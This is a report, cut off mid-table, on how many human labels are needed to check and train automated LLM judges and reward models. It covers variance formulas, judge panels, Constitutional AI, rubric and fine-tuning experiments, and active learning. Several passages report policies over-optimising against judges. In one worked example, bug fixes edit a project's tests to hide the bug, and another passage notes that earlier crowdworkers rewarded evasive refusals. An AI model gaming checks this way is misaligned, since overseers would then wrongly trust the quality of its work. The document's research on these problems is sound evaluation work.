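Suppose the judge has scored so many cases that its overall average is practically exact. The variance of the weighted estimate is then

$$\frac{\sigma_y^2 - 2\lambda\,\text{Cov}(y,s) + \lambda^2\sigma_s^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma_y^2$ and $\sigma_s^2$ are the variances of the experts' and the judge's scores. It is smallest when $\lambda = \text{Cov}(y,s)/\sigma_s^2$, and substituting that value leaves

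$$\frac{\sigma_y^2(1-\rho^2)}{n}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's and the experts' scores. Averaging the labels alone gives $\sigma_y^2/n$. The judge's scores have therefore made $n$ labels as good as $n/(1-\rho^2)$. A correlation of 0.5 makes each label worth 1.33 labels, a correlation of 0.7 makes it worth almost two, and a correlation of 0.9 makes it worth 5.3. For the judge in the table, $\rho^2$ is 0.64, so 200 labels do the work of about 560.

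More judge scores can't raise this ceiling. For pass-or-fail scores and random sampling, Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better, unless it models how the scores depend on the particular task. The obstacle is that the developer has to learn the judge's error rates from the labels. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, work out what would happen if the developer already knew them exactly. The variance would then be

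$$\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n+N\rho^2}$$

so each additional judge score would be worth $\rho^2$ of a label, and there would be no ceiling at all. In practice nobody knows the error rates exactly, and if a developer assumes slightly wrong ones, the resulting bias remains however many scores the judge provides.

#### The factor-of-two limit

A judge's rate of agreement with experts is a poor guide to how many expert labels it will save. If a model's outputs are good 95% of the time, a judge that rejects 5% of them at random will agree with the experts on 90.5% of cases. This judge has no bias on average, but its scores are uncorrelated with the experts', so it saves no labels.

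Dorner and colleagues' main result is about judges that are no more accurate than the model they assess. If the agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the model's pass rate, then $\rho^2$ is at most one half. The developer therefore still needs at least half as many labels as without a judge.

Counting false alarms shows why. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are bad and the judge also makes 50 errors, giving 95% agreement. If it catches 40 of the bad outputs, it misses ten, and its other 40 errors must be good outputs that it rejected. Half of its 80 rejections are false alarms. Any judge that errs at least as often as the model fails will raise at least one false alarm for every failure it catches. The squared correlation is

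$$\rho^2 = \frac{v-f}{1-f}\times\frac{k-r}{1-r}$$

where $f$ is the share of outputs that are bad, $r$ the share that the judge rejects, $v$ the share of its rejections that are right and $k$ the share of bad outputs that it catches. For a judge that does better than chance, the second factor is at most 1. The first is at most one half, because $v$ is at most one half. In the example, $\rho^2$ is 0.37, so this judge with 95% agreement makes each label worth only 1.6.

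The judge may therefore reduce the number of human labels needed by less as the policy improves during training. The judge in the table agrees with the experts 90% of the time, and when 60% of the rollouts were good, it made each human label as informative as 2.8 labels used without the judge. If agreement stays at 90% when 90% of the rollouts are good, that figure can be at most 1.8.

Dorner and colleagues also used real benchmark results to calculate how much an automated judge could, at most, reduce the number of human labels needed. On MMLU, the reduction was less than half in every case except when the strongest models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was less than half even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B, and in many cases it was far smaller. On MT-Bench, where experts compare two models' responses to the same request, GPT-4 judged six models, and the reduction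 came close to half in some cases but never reached it.

Judges can do a little better by giving probabilities instead of verdicts. When Llama 3.1 405B did this on MMLU, the savings rose for every model it judged. They stayed below a factor of two for Claude 3.5, which is stronger than the judge, and for slightly weaker models such as GPT-4. They slightly exceeded a factor of two for Llama 3 70B, which is about 5% less accurate than the judge.

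These models are old, but the limit depends only on how the judge's accuracy compares with the model's. The factor-of-two limit doesn't apply when checking an output is much easier than producing it, or when there is plenty of data for training a specialised judge. If the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to a factor of 20. Many training tasks are like this, such as mathematics problems with a reference answer. Companies also keep using weaker, cheaper models, which a stronger judge can assess with fewer labels. In other cases, such as a new model's open-ended work, a developer should plan on the judge saving at most half the labels.

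### Planning the sample

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns this reasoning into a formula for planning a study. The starting point is $n^*$, the number of labels the study would need without a judge. If the judge scores $N$ cases and experts label a random $n$ of them, the estimate is equally precise when

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n^*} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sigma^2+\left(\frac{N}{n}-1\right)\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)\right]$$

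Here $N$ includes the labelled cases. The first term in the brackets is the variance that would remain if experts had labelled everything, and the second is the penalty for relying on the judge elsewhere. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{n^*(1-\rho^2)}{1-n^*\rho^2/N}$$

As $N$ grows, the denominator approaches 1 and $n$ falls towards $n^*(1-\rho^2)$. At this floor, $n^*/n$ is $1/(1-\rho^2)$, the same limit as before. When $\rho^2$ is at most one half, a study that would need 200 labels without a judge still needs at least 100.

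In Kim's example, $n^*$ is 200 and earlier data put $\rho^2$ at 0.7 (Kim writes $R^2$ for this estimate). The floor is 60 labels:

| Cases the judge scores | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| 200 | 200 |
| 400 | about 92 |
| 2,000 | about 65 |
| unlimited | 60 |

Kim's text pairs the 400 judge scores with a budget of 100 labels, though the formula requires only 350 scores for that many labels. Most of the benefit comes from the first few hundred scores, and going from 2,000 scores to an unlimited number saves only about five labels.

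The plan depends on the estimate of $\rho^2$, which may come from a small pilot study. If the developer assumes 0.7 and the true value is 0.5, the 65 labels and 2,000 scores give the precision of about 126 labels instead of 200. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value of $\rho^2$. The formula applies only to averages, not to rare failures.

#### Dividing the labels between groups

If the judge is less reliable on some kinds of case than on others, the experts should label more of those cases. Kim's example has two groups of 500 cases, with $\rho^2$ at 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second, and the target is again the precision of 200 labels. The plan with the fewest labels uses 33 in the first group and 61 in the second, 94 in all. A plan with 150 in the first group and 45 in the second is just as precise but uses 195.

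That comparison makes the method look better than it is, because few people would choose the second plan. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101 labels, only seven more than the most efficient plan. In Kim's wider calculations, the saving over equal rates reached 12.9% when the judge was excellent on one group and nearly useless on the other, but was barely 2% when the difference was moderate.

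A developer can also group cases by the judge's score. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, sorted outputs by score into ten bands. They sampled outputs for human labeling from each band in proportion to its size, then averaged the human labels, weighting each band by its size. This prevents high-scoring or low-scoring outputs from being overrepresented by chance. The method needs no correction formula, and the final average doesn't include the judge's scores.

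They tested this on existing sets of human labels by revealing a quarter of the labels and comparing the estimate with the full set. Without the bands, the mean squared error was 1.07 to 1.62 times as large on three sets of human preferences. It was up to 2.96 times as large on a task where people check whether cited evidence supports an answer, perhaps because checking a cited passage is easier than finding the answer. With the bands, the best possible linear correction reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%, because the bands had already used most of the information in the scores.

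Using too many bands can make results worse when labels are scarce. In one test with 100 labels and four types of task, five bands per type worked better than ten, which left 30 of the 40 bands with only two labels each.

It is riskier to use the judge's confidence to decide where labels are needed. When Liu and colleagues gave fewer labels to bands in which the judge seemed confident, the error fell by 49.5% for one question-answering system but rose by 71.7% for another. In the worse case, the judge was almost certain about the outputs in its top band, so the rule cut that band's labels from 25 to five, but people had accepted only 77% of those outputs.

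### Panels of judges

Since a single judge saves so few labels, a developer might hope to do better with several. That works only if the judges make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. For each question, the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the panel is worth

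$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/4.13, or about 2.2. As $k$ grows, the formula approaches $1/\bar\phi$, so no number of similar judges would be worth more than about 2.6. Five judges already provide almost two.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the questions, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimates that nine judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% if their errors had been independent. On two related sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Giving more weight to better judges barely helped, even when the method had access to the correct answers. A test on pairs of chatbot responses also found that the panel was worth only about two independent votes, so the problem isn't confined to one type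 of question.

Even a unanimous panel can be wrong. All nine judges agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on about 29 of them. A developer who sends experts only the cases where judges disagree would miss such errors.

Larger panels have the same weakness. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used the same kinds of question and found that 32 judges were worth only about two independent votes. When they measured how closely the panel's votes matched the range of human opinion on each question, the 32 judges did as well as 2.3 to 3.75 people chosen at random, and doubling the panel would have added about 0.1 of a person at most. Choosing different judges helped more than adding more. In small panels of the most accurate models, replacing one or two with less accurate but more distinctive ones raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

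Each additional judge also increases the need for human labels, because the developer has to learn how much to trust it. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) reports that simple methods of combining judges often capture most of the useful signal on current benchmarks, and that more elaborate ones need enough labels to support them.

### Results with small label sets

The most optimistic result comes from *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026), which recommends keeping the full panel of judges, including weak ones, whenever at least 30 labels are available. Weak judges can help developers reliably estimate the probability that one response is better than another. A judge that is right only 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, once developers learn from the labels to reverse its verdicts. Disagreement between judges can also identify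 harder cases. On RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known answers, a panel of 104 judges needed 75 labels to reach an error level that the five most accurate judges needed more than 300 labels to reach.

However, the errors Li reports are suspiciously small. They are measured in log loss, which is at least 0.69 for any prediction on the wrong side of 50%. On another benchmark, JudgeBench, the full panel's average loss was 0.016, so it could have been wrong on at most 2.3% of pairs. Before the final adjustment, which mainly rescales a single score, the same panel was wrong on 26%. The adjustment could remove nearly all the mistakes if almost every pair had the same correct answer, for example because the better response always came first, but then a constant guess would do just as well. The figure of 75 labels is weak evidence until someone rules this out.

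Lee and colleagues' results are less dramatic and easier to trust. They used a random tenth of the human-labelled comparisons on Chatbot Arena to correct GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts on the rest, and repeated this 100 times for each of six models. The correction reduced the bias for all six. Their 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but were 18 to 27 points wide. Intervals that wide can reveal a badly biased judge, but not whether this week's policy is two points better than last week's.

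Shen and colleagues tried to get more from small samples by using the labels to set a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates, then ruling out estimates outside it. This introduces a little bias but reduces the variance. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot responses, they cut the mean squared error by up to about 9%. When they also grouped cases by the judge's confidence, the reduction reached about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarcest. Getting the same reductions by adding labels would take about 10% more labels for the 9% reduction and about 43% more for the 30% reduction.

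## How many human labels it takes to train the automated feedback

The number of human labels needed to build an automated judge ranges from zero, for a language model that follows written principles, to around 100,000, for a reward model meant to handle any kind of request. These counts are hard to compare because some labels took a person about four seconds and others are detailed critiques.

### Fitting a reward model to people's choices

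Developers usually turn a language model into a reward model by giving it a new final layer that outputs a single number instead of the next word. The *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952, connects these numbers to people's choices between pairs of responses. If the reward model gives response A the score $r_A$ and response B the score $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person will choose A is

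$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The formula gives 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), so the model predicts that a person will choose A 73% of the time. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, which is 0.31 if they chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. To reduce the total penalty, training widens the gap between the scores for each vote for A, with a weight of 0.27, and narrows it for each vote for B, with a weight of 0.73. If people choose A in 73% of similar comparisons, these adjustments cancel out and the gap stays at 1. If they choose A 90% of the time, the gap grows to 2.2. The model can therefore learn from simple choices how strongly people tend to prefer one kind of response to another.

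When a reward model learns from choices between two responses, only the gap between their scores matters, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. This does no harm in a training loop that compares rollouts for the same question, but the score alone doesn't show whether a response is good enough. Each choice also provides at most one bit of information, and less when the model could already predict it. If the model is 95% confident in its prediction, the expected information is about 0.3 bits. A reward model that learns what people want from choices alone therefore needs a lot of them.

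### Games and simulated robots

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained policies on seven Atari games and eight simulated robotics tasks without giving the policies access to the score. This took fewer human labels than one might expect. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the clip in which better things happened. They spent three to five seconds on each pair.

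With 700 comparisons per task, the robot policies did nearly as well as policies trained on the true score. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, with mixed results. When a program that knew the true score did the labeling, 3,300 labels were enough to match or come close to training on the true score in *BeamRider* and *Pong*, but the method never matched it in *Space Invaders* or *Breakout*. On most games, human labels worked about as well as the program's or slightly worse, and often only matched what the program achieved with 40% fewer labels. On *Qbert*, the policy never got past the first level with human labels, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On the driving game *Enduro*, human labels beat training on the true score. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, which helped because the policy rarely overtook one by chance. Each of these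 results for human labels comes from a single run.

People saw only a small part of what the policies did. The paper by Christiano and colleagues reports human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, while a separately published abstract for it gives about 0.1%. The experimental details allow a better estimate for Atari. People compared 5,500 pairs of 25-timestep clips, a total of 275,000 timesteps, and training ran for 50 million timesteps. They therefore saw at most 0.55% of the play, or about five hours out of over 900.

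People also make careless mistakes, and the plain Bradley-Terry formula penalizes them heavily. If the reward model puts two clips six points apart and a contractor clicks the wrong one, the penalty is 6.0, enough to distort the scores of many other clips. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten was random, which lowers the penalty for that click to about 3.0. They recorded ties as half a vote for each clip and dropped the pairs that people couldn't compare.

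The same method worked for behaviour that had no existing score. It taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated that computing cost about $25 and human labour about $36 at the US minimum wage, so labels were no longer the main obstacle. Those savings came from tasks that an untrained person can judge in seconds, unlike most of the jobs that companies now train language models to do.

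### Turning a language model into a judge

The reward models for Atari were small networks that started with no knowledge of the games. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about good and bad work, so developers can often make it a judge with instructions alone. These may be general principles or a *rubric*, which lists specific criteria and the points for each. Developers can also include a few graded examples before the case to be judged.

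Written principles replaced a whole category of human labels in an early experiment at Anthropic. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to train an assistant to be harmless without asking anyone to label harmful responses. They wrote 16 principles, one of which asks for the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The labelling worked like this:

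1. The assistant wrote two responses to a prompt designed to draw out harmful content.
2. A language model received the conversation, one of the principles chosen at random, and the responses as options A and B, after a few worked examples of the same task.
3. The researchers read off the probabilities that the model gave to "A" and "B" as its answer. If these were 0.60 and 0.20, say, they would rescale them to 0.75 and 0.25.
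4. They trained a reward model to predict those probabilities, then trained the assistant against the reward model.

Training on the judge's probabilities worked much better than simply recording the likelier option as the winner. When the judge reasoned in writing before it answered, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and the assistant trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

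This produced 182,831 comparisons about harm without any human labels. But the same reward model also learned from 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, 43% of the total. People had also written 42,496 of the prompts, and crowdworkers made more than 18,000 further comparisons to test the finished models. The principles replaced human labels only for comparisons about harm, which the language model could already judge fairly well.

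Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant as less harmful than one trained on human harm labels. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the human-labelled assistant, because the standard had changed since its labels were collected. Earlier crowdworkers had often rewarded evasive answers such as "I can't answer that", while those comparing the assistants were told to prefer responses that explained their objection. Principles are more practical when standards change, because a developer can rewrite one in an afternoon but may need weeks to replace 100,000 labels. Bai and colleagues also found that too much training against the AI-labelled reward model made the assistant preachy and led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

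### Relabelling as training goes on

When the judge isn't good enough to begin with, developers have to teach it with expert labels. The best evidence on how many labels this takes comes from *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026). Ye and Benton studied two tasks that experts can judge well but no program can mark. In one, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI safety research and planned the best first experiment.

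Hiring human experts for the full experiment would have cost too much, so stronger models stood in for them, with Claude Opus 4.1 judging the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 the plans. This "expert" wrote a detailed critique of each piece, then scored it out of 100. The judge that scored nearly everything during training started as the same model as the policy. The difference in ability between expert and judge imitates the one between a human specialist and a cheap automated grader.

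Ye and Benton report results as *performance gap recovered*:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s_{\text{method}} - s_{\text{start}}}{s_{\text{expert}} - s_{\text{start}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{start}}$ is the policy's average expert score before training, $s_{\text{method}}$ is its score after training with the method under test, and $s_{\text{expert}}$ is its score after training directly on roughly 100,000 expert scores. Direct training raised the scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, so a method that improves the stories by 13.7 points recovers 35% of the gap. The ceiling, $s_{\text{expert}}$, is inexact because the researchers chose by hand where to stop training, as the outputs became too alike with more of it.

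Training on the unimproved judge recovered 8% of the gap for stories and 39% for plans. These figures overstate how well the judge works, because the expert checked the policy every 50 to 100 steps and the researchers kept the version from just before its score began to fall.

#### Better instructions for the judge

The cheaper way to improve the judge was to rewrite its instructions. For the stories, the loop went as follows:

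1. The current policy writes new stories, and the expert grades a sample of them.
2. The expert model compares its own gradings of ten stories with the judge's and writes a rubric that should bring the judge into line. It repeats this until there are 20 candidate rubrics.
3. The judge applies every candidate to 800 stories that the expert has graded. The three rubrics whose scores best track the expert's go forward, and the judge's new score is their average.
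4. The policy trains against this score for 50 steps.
5. The expert grades 100 of the policy's latest stories. If their average hasn't fallen significantly, training continues from step 4. If it has, the loop starts again from step 1.

Four rounds used about 3,000 expert labels, 50 times fewer than direct training, and recovered up to 35% of the gap. Most of the labels were used to choose between rubrics and check for over-optimisation, and few to write the rubrics, so even a judge that learns from ten examples can need thousands of labels to manage. Almost all the improvement came before the second round. After that, the judge gave nearly top marks to everything, and new rubrics did little to help it tell good stories from bad again.

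For the research plans, rubrics also recovered about 35% with 30 times fewer labels than direct training, but this was no better than the 39% from the unimproved judge. Showing the judge five complete expert gradings instead of a rubric mostly failed on both tasks. Using separate examples for each story topic recovered about 35% with around 5,000 labels, but the same approach did not help with the plans.

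#### Retraining the judge

Fine-tuning, which changes the judge's internal numbers, worked much better. Ye and Benton trained the judge to reproduce the expert's written gradings, starting with a large batch on outputs from the untrained policy. Every few hundred steps they collected a new batch on the current policy's outputs and trained the judge again. They tried several batch sizes:

| How the judge was improved | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
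|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Fine-tuning, 3,000 labels at first and 1,500 per update | about 80% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning, larger batches | 80% to 100% | 100% |

For the stories, fine-tuning recovered about 80% of the gap with up to 20 times fewer labels than direct training. Recovering the whole gap took a batch of 20,000 labels and then another of 10,000, which was only three times fewer than direct training. For the plans, fine-tuning recovered the whole gap with ten times fewer labels.

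These are still large numbers. If 3,000 labels are a fiftieth of what direct training needs, direct training needs about 150,000, so recovering 80% of the gap takes about 7,500 labels and recovering all of it about 50,000. At 20 minutes per label, the rubrics would take 1,000 hours of expert time, the 80% result 2,500 hours, and the full result nearly 17,000 hours, which is more than eight years of full-time work. A project with one or two experts could collect enough labels for the 80% result but not for the full one. Ye and Benton attribute the shortfall at 80% mainly to training that became unstable in later rounds, which better settings might have prevented, so some of it may not be due to the labels.

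Fine-tuning the story judge on too few labels made its scores track the expert's less closely than before any training. It took thousands of labels to clearly improve the judge. A developer with only a few hundred labels would probably get better results by writing a rubric.

#### Critiques and bare scores

Ye and Benton also trained a story judge on the expert's scores alone, using as many labels as the largest fine-tuning run. Each update made this judge's scores match the expert's more closely again, but within 200 steps the policy was again producing stories that the judge overrated. The judges trained on full critiques remained reliable for far longer.

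One likely reason is that many explanations fit a bare score. If a story gets 62, the judge can't tell whether the expert disliked the ending or the clichés, and it may pick up on something irrelevant that happened to go with low scores, such as length. A critique gives the reason, which still applies when the policy starts writing a different kind of story. In a further test that supports this, the researchers showed the judge the expert's critique without the score, had it write its own grading, and then trained it to produce that grading without seeing the critique. This recovered about 80% of the gap, the same as training on an equal number of complete gradings. An expert who finds it hard to put a number on a story could therefore leave the number out.

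But the two judges also differed in how they scored. The one trained on critiques wrote out its reasoning before giving a score, while the one trained on scores gave a number immediately. Some of the advantage may come from writing out the reasoning first, which doesn't require critiques from the expert. Separating the two effects would require training a judge that writes out its reasoning but learns only from the expert's scores.

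Written feedback has reduced the number of labels needed in other experiments. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* used it to train a policy directly and matched a standard reinforcement learning method on summarisation with 20% of the training samples.

Critiques save money only if they reduce the number of labels enough to make up for the time spent writing them. The model standing in for the expert writes critiques at almost no cost, but a person might need 20 minutes to read a rollout and another ten to explain the verdict. Each label would then cost 50% more, so critiques would save money only if they cut the number of labels by more than a third. When work takes a long time to read but little time to comment on, a much smaller reduction is enough.

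#### Why hard cases did not help

Ye and Benton tried two alternatives to picking examples for the judge's instructions at random, and neither made the judge track the expert any better. One picked the stories on which ten gradings by the same judge varied most, and the other picked those on which the judge and the expert disagreed most. Random choice can seem wasteful because it may use expert labels on cases that the judge already gets right.

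The instructions had room for only five to ten examples, and two rubrics written from the same examples differed more in quality than the averages for the different ways of choosing examples. Writing 20 rubrics and keeping the best therefore helped more than choosing examples carefully. Picking by disagreement also saves no labels, since the expert has to grade the whole pool to find the disagreements. These tests covered only the judge's instructions, so they don't rule out a benefit from choosing cases when a judge learns from thousands of them. In Google DeepMind's study of a nine-billion-parameter model, part of the large saving came from picking informative pairs.

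#### What one or two runs can show

Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, because every run means training a model from start to finish. They report that repeated runs differed less than the methods did, and chance is very unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 8% and 80%. But one or two runs are too few to tell whether the unimproved judge's 39% on research plans is really better than the rubrics' 35%.

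Two runs give almost no information about how much results vary from run to run. If they recovered 75% and 85% of the gap, the standard 95% interval for the method's true average would run from 16% to 144%. Concluding that the true average is near 80% requires assuming that this method varies about as much as similar ones. That assumption is reasonable here, but only for conclusions that would still hold if the estimate were off by about ten points.

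The stand-in expert is a bigger reason for caution. It doesn't tire, and its standard for a good story doesn't change, though its scores for the same story vary by four or five points. Human experts may disagree with one another much more, and their judgments may be harder for a model to imitate. For the research plans, the judge and the expert were both Claude models, which may help explain why the judge did so well before any training and needed so few labels afterwards.

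### Forty million comparisons from a small checked core

The judges described so far were each built for one task. A general reward model has to cover coding, advice, mathematics, fiction and much else. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Skywork AI made one by using a small set of human-checked labels to clean up a very large set of doubtful ones. The company started with 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% involved AI-written prompts or responses, and many of the labels were unreliable.

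The first stage ran for eight rounds and handled about a million pairs. In each round, people checked some pairs under a strict protocol to make a *gold* set, and language models labelled many more to make a *silver* set. For each pair it labelled, a language model was given up to eight similar gold pairs with their human labels. The team then trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. For each gold pair, the team added similar unlabelled pairs to the next round: eight if the reward model got the gold pair wrong, four if it was right with 60% confidence, and one if it was right with 90% confidence.

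No people took part in the second stage, which covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs. Two reward models, one trained only on human-checked labels, and the language models filtered the existing labels, leaving about 26 million pairs. When people checked a random sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models had kept and 92% of the decisions to reverse a label.

Liu and colleagues say that people fully checked fewer than 500,000 pairs, a couple of percent of the final training data. The true number may be much lower, because they also report 2,000 to 3,000 human annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total, which is less than half a percent of the data. At their estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 per label, that many labels would have cost about $8,000 to $82,000.

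The human core made a large difference. After the eight rounds of the first stage, the team compared reward models trained on differently treated versions of the same data, using their average score on standard tests of whether a reward model prefers the better response:

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original labels | 72.2 |
| Filtered by AI alone | 74.2 |
| Filtered by AI alone, with rejected labels reversed | 74.5 |
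| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, with rejected labels reversed | 83.0 |

Reversing the rejected labels added four points when human labels had guided the filtering and almost nothing when they hadn't. Reversing a label helps only if the filter was right to reject it. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to the small starting set didn't improve the model, but an eight-billion-parameter reward model trained on 290,000 of the filtered pairs beat the best earlier open one, which was almost nine times as large.

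The benefit of human labels depended heavily on what the labellers had to work with. In one test, the starting reward model scored 71.0. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised this by 0.4 points, but the choice of pairs alone could make a 0.6-point difference. Labels from people who also had notes on what a good answer should contain raised it by 1.1 points. When labellers could also use search engines and AI assistants, and had to follow the full protocol, the gain was 3.2 points. The "human" labels in this project therefore come from people who had a lot of AI help. A set of these labels might well be more useful than a set of quick labels ten times as large.

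The value of the human core may shrink as language models improve. Liu and colleagues couldn't afford to run the newest reasoning models over the whole dataset, so the AI-only rows in the table don't show the best that AI filtering could do. They also combined all the project's language models into a single judge, which beat their best reward model on two tests of factual and logical correctness but lost on the others, which mostly involve taste and style. Human labels will probably stay useful longest on questions of taste and style, where a stronger model has no fact to look up.

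### What the number depends on

A judge that starts out better needs fewer labels. The Atari reward models had to learn each game from nothing and needed thousands of comparisons, while the language model in *Constitutional AI* could already recognise most harmful responses and needed none. Ye and Benton's results fit this pattern, since the judge that recovered 39% of the gap unaided later needed a smaller share of the labels than the one that recovered 8%. The tasks and the experts also differed, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But simple instructions add less to a judge that starts out well, as happened with the rubrics for research plans. Before buying labels for training, a developer should find out how closely the judge's scores already track the experts'. For a difficult task, Ye and Benton needed around 1,000 expert labels to measure this cleanly, which is a substantial part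 of a small budget.

The information in each label matters as much as the number of labels. Christiano and colleagues found that the reward model learned far more from a comparison of two clips than from a comparison of two single frames, although people could judge the clips almost as quickly. Longer clips helped further, but past a certain length, viewing time grew in proportion to clip length. The critiques in Ye and Benton's experiments and the protocol at Skywork AI involve the same tradeoff between information and time on a larger scale. It makes more sense to plan in hours of expert time than in labels, and to keep adding detail to each label as long as doing so takes little time compared with reading the case.

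Finally, labels need to cover the kinds of output the policy produces as training changes it. Christiano and colleagues collected 500 of their 5,500 Atari comparisons before training began and the rest during the run, at a gradually falling rate. The reward model learned only from the latest 3,000, so that it reflected the policy's current play. A very broad dataset can partly replace labels collected during training. Liu and colleagues used their finished reward model to train a version of Llama 3.1 8B without collecting new labels, and the trained model's average score on four benchmarks rose from 33.2 to 40.9. Training with the best of their older reward models gave 34.4. They didn't report how far this training could go before experts would have seen the quality fall.

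Ye and Benton tested the point more directly by taking the story judges from successive rounds of fine-tuning and using each one, without further updates, to train a fresh policy. The judges from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap, but the first judge, which had been trained only on the untrained policy's stories, did not. The later judges had also learned from more labels, but on stories like the untrained policy's they tracked the expert's grades no better than the first judge did. Their advantage appeared only after several hundred steps, when the new policy had begun to write the kind of story that was missing from the first judge's training data.

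## Which cases the humans should label

The simplest way to choose cases for humans to label is at random, but most of the labels then confirm verdicts that the judge already got right. *Active learning* instead chooses the cases whose labels are expected to improve the judge most, so it can require fewer labels. However, the labelled cases are then unrepresentative of the rest, and the most common methods miss mistakes that the judge makes with high confidence.

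### Four rules on one set of cases

Suppose a judge has passed 1,000 bug fixes and given each one a probability that the experts would accept it. A second judge has also scored them. If experts read all 1,000, they would reject 150:

| Kind of fix | Cases | Judge's probability | Second judge | Experts would reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 700 | 98% | passes | 14 |
| Close calls | 100 | 54% | passes | 46 |
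| Unfamiliar library | 100 | 90% | rejects | 40 |
| Edited tests | 100 | 99% | passes | 50 |

The fixes in the last row also change the project's tests, and half of them do so only to hide the bug.

The developer can afford 100 labels. One measure of what a label teaches is the squared gap between the judge's probability and the expert's verdict, counting acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0. If the judge gives a probability $p$ and the experts accept a share $g$ of such cases, a label removes an average error of

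$$g(1-p)^2+(1-g)p^2$$

For the unfamiliar library, this is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81, or 0.33. Here is what 100 labels achieve on average under four rules:

| Rule | Where the labels go | Rejections found | Error removed per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | all kinds, in proportion | 15 | 0.12 |
| Judge least sure | close calls | 46 | 0.25 |
| Judges disagree | unfamiliar library | 40 | 0.33 |
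| Greatest predicted benefit | edited tests | 50 | 0.49 |

Labelling the close calls uncovers more rejections than labelling the disagreements but removes less error, because the judge is already near 50% on those. Labelling the edited tests removes the most error, because the judge is sure about them and often wrong.

The predicted benefit depends on $g$, which nobody knows until the experts have read the cases, so the developer has to estimate it from earlier labels on similar fixes or from other models' predictions. If those models also predict that the experts will accept 99% of the fixes with edited tests, the predicted benefit of labeling one of them falls to 0.01. The developer would then have the experts label cases involving the unfamiliar library instead.

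### Results from experiments

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao et al., 2026) compared all four rules, using each to choose 20% of the cases for true labels. A small language model predicted which of two responses each of many invented people would prefer, and true labels replaced its predictions in the chosen cases. The paper estimated a label's benefit with the formula above, using the average prediction of three other models as $g$. On one of its four main data sets, random choice achieved 25% of the improvement that perfect choice would have brought. The figure was 33% for choosing where the small model was unsure, 37% for choosing where the other models disagreed, and 57% for choosing by predicted benefit. Results on the other three data sets were almost the same.

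Choosing cases by uncertainty was hardly better than choosing at random for the tenth of people whose preferences the labels represented worst. After training, a version of the predicted-benefit rule closed 75% to 86% of the gap between a policy trained entirely on the small model's labels and one trained entirely on true labels, while choosing by uncertainty closed 40% to 49%.

The preferences in this study were synthetic, and the comparison may make predicted benefit look better than it is. If the other models predict people's choices better than the small one does, a developer could use them as the judge instead and avoid many of the errors without any human labels.

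Other gains have been smaller. In *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of failures in systems that people and AI control together, a classifier reached the same accuracy with 300 labelled runs chosen by uncertainty as with 400 chosen at random. Ye and Benton found no gain from choosing the examples for their judge's instructions.

Targeting can also fail because of the cases that nobody labels. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained language models on mathematics problems with the correct answer to only 20% of them. For the rest, the training program treated the model's most common answer as correct. These were the average scores of a four-billion-parameter model on six tests:

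| Correct answers supplied | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
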